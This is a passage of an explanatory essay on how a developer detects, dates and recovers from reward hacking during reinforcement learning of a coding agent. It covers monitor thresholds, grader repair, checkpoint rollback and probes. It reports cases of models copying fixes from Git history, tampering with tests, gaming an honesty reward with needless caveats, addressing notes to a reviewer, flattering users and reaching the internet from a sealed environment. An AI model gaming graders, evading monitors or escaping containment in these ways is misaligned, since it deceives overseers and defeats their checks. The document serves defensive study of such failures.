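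### Confirming the exploit and dating its start

One expert's verdict is too little evidence for discarding a week of training. A second expert should examine the same episode, and both should look for the same exploit in other recent ones. Training can usually continue in the meantime. If the exploit is real, another day of training is wasted, but pausing would have lost that day too, and if it is a false alarm, continuing loses nothing. A pause makes more sense when the agent could do harm while the experts check, or when the company has another use for the hardware.

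To find out when the exploit began, the company refits its monitor on the confirmed cases and runs it over saved episodes. The strict threshold from the earlier example, with 40% recall and a 0.2% false positive rate, works better for this than the middle one, with 80% and 5%. In a 50-step window of 25,000 episodes, the strict threshold produces about 50 false alarms, with a standard deviation of about seven. The exploit raises the count by two standard deviations once it reaches 0.14% of episodes. The middle threshold produces about 1,250 false alarms, with a standard deviation of about 34, so the exploit has to reach 0.37% of episodes to raise the count by two standard deviations. If the number of episodes with the exploit grows 1% per step, the company can detect it about 100 steps earlier in the run with the strict threshold.

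Reading the flagged episodes can show that the exploit began even earlier. If 0.1% of the episodes in a window contain it, the strict threshold flags 60 episodes, about ten of which are real cases. An engineer checking only for one known trick can read those 60 much faster than she could fully audit them.

Research definitions of onset would date an exploit too late for choosing a checkpoint to return to. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studies policies that learn to fool an AI judge, and counts a loophole as exploited once its share of answers has risen by five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. If the coding agent's exploit starts at one episode in 1,000, it takes about 400 steps to rise that far. A checkpoint saved just before then would already contain most of the exploit's growth.

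The monitor may also miss early forms of the exploit that look different from the confirmed cases. The company can test a candidate checkpoint by having it attempt 3,000 of the affected tasks, which takes about an hour and a half. If a reliable check finds no exploit in those attempts, the true rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Otherwise the company tries an older checkpoint, losing half a day's training for every 50 steps it goes back.

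### Repairing the task or grader

Before resuming training, the company has to repair whatever let the exploit earn reward, which is often something outside the reward formula. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes coding agents that found a bug's official fix in the repository's Git history, the record of past changes, or copied finished code from leftover build files. The developers deleted the revealing history and copies, and they restored protected test files so that the agent's edits couldn't affect the final score.

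*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes similar cleaning. The developers also graded each submission in a separate environment, so that the agent's changes to its own environment would not carry over into the grader. To find other faulty tasks, they looked for nearly identical submissions that received different grades. The search has to be wide because, according to *Avalon-M1* (2026), solutions leaked through everything the model could see, including feedback text, error messages, file metadata and the network.

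The company can test a repaired grader before training with it. When the new grader rescores past episodes, confirmed exploits should lose their reward, and honest episodes that passed an audit should keep theirs. *Avalon-M1* adds that an empty submission, or an agent that does nothing, should score about zero.

For a harder test, the company can run the discarded policy on the repaired tasks and see whether it can still exploit them, since by step 1,600 it is very good at this exploit. *MiMo-V2.6* describes a similar check before training, in which agents looked for hacks over several rounds of cleaning.

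### Resuming, and checking that the exploit stays away

A checkpoint for this purpose needs more than the policy's parameters. *AutoRL* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of AI agents that supervises a reinforcement learning run and restarts it when a change requires it. A restart restores the optimiser's state and the position in the training data as well as the parameters. Many optimisers keep a running average of past gradients, so if the company kept the average from step 1,600, the first new updates would still push the policy toward the exploit. If the algorithm uses a replay buffer, the company also has to remove or rescore the exploit episodes in it.

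The company should keep its newest proxy and all its verdicts, which contain what it has learned about the exploit. It also needs a way to tell the runs apart, because after the rollback there will be two policies from "step 1,200". Tang and colleagues identify each point in training by its run as well as its step, and they record which checkpoint each run came from. Without such records, the company could attach a late verdict on the old policy to the new one. At step 1,600, all 1,000 audits in progress are on episodes from the discarded policy, and the experts' time may be better spent working out when the exploit began and repairing it.

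In one 14.7-day run, the system restarted a coding agent's training after 11 failures, and the agent's success rate on software engineering tasks still rose from 52% to 65%. Those failures were technical faults, so the run shows that repeated restarts are workable, but not that they remove exploits.

After resuming training, the company can run the refitted monitor on every episode and regularly have the agent attempt the affected tasks. Random audits take longer to become informative. In the first run, an audit didn't catch the exploit until step 1,600, so clean audits before that step in the new run are only weak evidence that the exploit hasn't returned.

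### What an early alarm saves

Waiting for the verdict accounts for 500 of the 650 lost steps. A monitor that raises an alarm within a day of the exploit's start could save most of that time, but only if the company can confirm the alarm quickly.

| How the company learns of the exploit | Acts at step | Steps lost | Days lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict from a random audit | 1,600 | 650 | 6.5 |
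| Alarm within a day, acted on at once | 1,100 | 150 | 1.5 |
| Alarm within a day, one day to confirm | 1,200 | 250 | 2.5 |
| Alarm within a day, full five-day audit to confirm | 1,600 | 650 | 6.5 |

An alarm saves no time if an ordinary audit follows it. The company therefore needs a shorter check for flagged episodes, in which an engineer reruns the code on secret tests or searches the logs for one specific kind of tampering.

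Some misconduct is easy to confirm this way. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report on OpenAI's monitoring system, describes a model that reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed, during a training run in September 2026. By OpenAI's account, its monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning of its frontier models while it strengthened the containment. In the invented case, 15 minutes is about one training step. But a new way of passing tests may be harder to notice than an escape, because it can look like ordinary progress for days, while an escape leaves network traffic from the first attempt.

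### Anthropic's rollback of Mythos Preview

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model in training. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some training prompts mentioned a reviewer, but the model also wrote these notes on tasks that didn't. It was also adding excessive disclaimers and caveats, which exploited a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic resumed from a checkpoint that predated both behaviours and changed the environments to keep the model from relearning them.

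The three days lost were less than half the loss in the invented case. The two behaviours were probably easier to catch than an exploit hidden in working code, because they appeared in the model's text. The honesty reward was itself a proxy, and the model had learned to add caveats, which scored well whether or not they made an answer more honest.

The rollback did not solve the wider problem, and by spring Anthropic was producing new environments faster than it could check them. It also found that it had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning in a fraction of runs, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt the software behind them, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. The company flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults including reward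 hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

Some faulty environments stayed in training because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 environments, 100 of them faulty, a monitor with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate would flag 80 faulty environments and 45 sound ones. If reviewers dismiss all the false alarms and a quarter of the correct warnings, 20 faulty environments that the monitor caught stay in use along with the 20 it missed, and recall drops from 80% to 60%. A second review of the 65 dismissed warnings could find many of the 20 wrongly dismissed environments, and it would take far less work than checking the 875 environments that the monitor never flagged.

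Anthropic suspects that its quality control prevented more severe incidents and that gaps in it may have contributed to those that occurred, but it has no comparison run to test this. The model trained on 80 hackable environments supports the idea that such faults can cause serious misconduct, but it doesn't show how much misconduct the rollback or the freeze prevented.

### Choosing tasks for the new run

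If the company cannot repair every task that allows the exploit, it can try to arrange the new run so that the exploit takes longer to spread. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) presents a simulator that predicts the onset of exploits, defined as the first step at which at least half of the attempts contain one. It makes this prediction for a given training recipe, meaning the starting model, the tasks and their order, and settings such as the learning rate.

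The simulator doesn't model the policy's parameters. For each task it keeps three probabilities, that an attempt will be correct, contain an exploit, or be neither. At each simulated step it draws attempts from these probabilities and updates them. In simplified form,

new probabilities ∝ α · old probabilities + β

Here α strengthens or weakens existing behaviour, and β adds the influence of attempts at other tasks. Both depend on which attempts the simulator has just drawn and how their rewards compare with those of other attempts at the same task. The researchers fit these effects to a few real training runs, then simulate a new recipe many times to get a range of possible onsets.

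The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to predict the median onset of cheating under eight recipes for a model with 4 billion. Both models solved programming problems and could cheat by writing their own test function. The predictions were off by 11.3% on average. Using five real runs of a recipe to predict five others gave an error of 23.5%, so onset varies a great deal even when the recipe stays the same. But the simulator was barely better than five real runs at predicting early onsets, which are the ones a company most needs to anticipate.

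Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose among hand-designed task orders. The four they selected reached onset 96.6% later on average than four baseline orders, and real training runs confirmed the delay. The rate of correct solutions without cheating was also slightly higher before onset. Starting with easy tasks, a common practice, made onset earlier. The researchers suggest this is because the hard tasks then come last, when few honest successes compete with the exploit. More attempts per task also tended to make onset earlier, probably because the policy finds a rare exploit sooner.

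The β terms also suggest which tasks to inspect first, because they estimate how strongly an exploit on one task encourages exploits on others. One of the highest-ranked tasks was a grid-colouring problem where the model had hard-coded the answers for a few grid sizes. How often an exploit occurs at first is a poor guide to how much it will spread. In a second environment, wrong solutions that happened to pass the visible examples were fairly common at the start and hard-coding was much rarer, but hard-coding later became dominant.

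For the coding agent, the discarded run could serve as one of the reference runs, but the simulator also needs each task's starting probabilities. Deng and colleagues estimated these for the test-function environment from 1,024 attempts at each of 992 problems, about a million attempts. The coding agent takes 20 days to generate that many episodes, so the company would need to accept rougher estimates or use fewer tasks. The simulator also predicts only exploits that a detector recognises, and delaying an exploit does not prevent it. The delay is most useful if the company stops training or repairs the remaining tasks before the exploit takes over.

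### Preparing a monitor on the earlier checkpoint

The discarded steps contain many examples of the exploit. Before resuming, the company can run those transcripts through the step-950 checkpoint and train a probe on its activations, so the new run has a monitor for this exploit from its first step. In the re-runs described earlier, a probe trained on the policy's own exploits worked best, though it was used as a penalty rather than a monitor.

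The probe will gradually stop fitting the policy as training changes the activations. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines how an unchanged probe performs after developers update the underlying model. The two kinds of text that the probe has to separate are still distinguishable in the updated model's activations. In a related study it cites, retraining the probe on the new activations typically recovered 98% of the lost ranking accuracy. The old threshold is less reliable because, once the scores have shifted, it can let through far more bad cases or flag far more good ones.

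The company should therefore also check the threshold when it re-scores known exploits each day. Shifting the new activations so that their average matches that of the probe's training data takes less work than refitting the probe. In another study the paper cites, this shift restored most of the recall lost after developers compressed a model. The paper's own tests of more elaborate corrections were less conclusive, since only one of three preregistered predictions held up. None of these results concerns a policy rewarded for evading the probe, so they apply best to a monitor that only raises alarms.

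### Does rollback select for hidden exploits?

If the company repeats training until no alarm sounds, it will accept any run whose exploit the monitor can't detect. Suppose 20% of runs develop a detectable exploit, 5% develop an undetectable one, and 75% develop neither. Among the runs the company accepts, the share with a hidden exploit is

5% / (100% − 20%) = 6.25%

The share of runs with a hidden exploit has risen from 5% to 6.25%, so the objection is correct. However, the share with any exploit has fallen from 25% to 6.25%. The odds of a hidden exploit against a clean run are still 1 to 15, because discarding the detected runs doesn't favor hidden exploits over clean runs.

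The selection is stronger when most runs go wrong.

| Runs with a detectable exploit | Runs with any exploit, without rollback | Accepted runs with a hidden exploit | Runs needed on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 6.25% | 1.25 |
| 60% | 65% | 12.5% | 2.5 |
| 90% | 95% | 50% | 10 |

In the last row, a run that raises no alarm is as likely to have a hidden exploit as to be clean. A company that has to roll back repeatedly should take that as a sign that its tasks are faulty and stop relying on a lack of alarms to show that a run is clean.

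The calculation also assumes that every new run has the same chances as the first. A poor repair can change those chances if it closes the visible route to an exploit but leaves a less visible one open. Suppose that after such a repair, 30% of new runs develop a hidden exploit and 20% a detectable one. Runs that began with an alarm then end with a hidden exploit 37.5% of the time, and the share of all runs that end with one rises to 12.5%. Each new run also keeps the first 950 steps of the old one, so rolling back doesn't remove a hidden exploit that developed before step 950.

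A penalty at every step creates much more pressure to evade the monitor than rollbacks do, because it keeps rewarding evasion throughout training. In the invented case, the penalty multiplies the odds of a variant that the monitor misses by 145 in 500 steps, whereas repeated rollbacks leave the odds of hidden exploits against clean runs at 1 to 15. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reports that penalties produced such evasion within single runs. GRAFT avoids this pressure because a flag doesn't lower an episode's reward.

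A rollback can act somewhat like a penalty if developers keep adjusting tasks, their order and other settings until the monitor stops flagging exploits. Choosing a task order with *SimHack* carries a little of this risk, because the simulator favours orders in which *detectable* exploits appear late.

The company can limit the risk by having experts audit a random sample from every run it accepts, without telling them whether the monitor raised an alarm. Even careful audits can miss serious problems. In its later assessment of the 2026 cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic writes that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment that severe.

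### Withdrawing a released model

"Rollback" can also mean replacing a model that people already use with an earlier version. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, because the update had made the model excessively flattering. A developer can do this quickly because the earlier version has already been in use and needs no further training. But the faulty reward or data remains, and the next model trained on it may behave the same way.

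Both kinds of rollback may be necessary. If users discover an exploit in the coding agent three months after its release, the company can restore the previous release the same day. To resume training from before the exploit, it needs checkpoints and sample episodes from more than three months ago, so it should keep some of both for at least as long as a released version stays in use.
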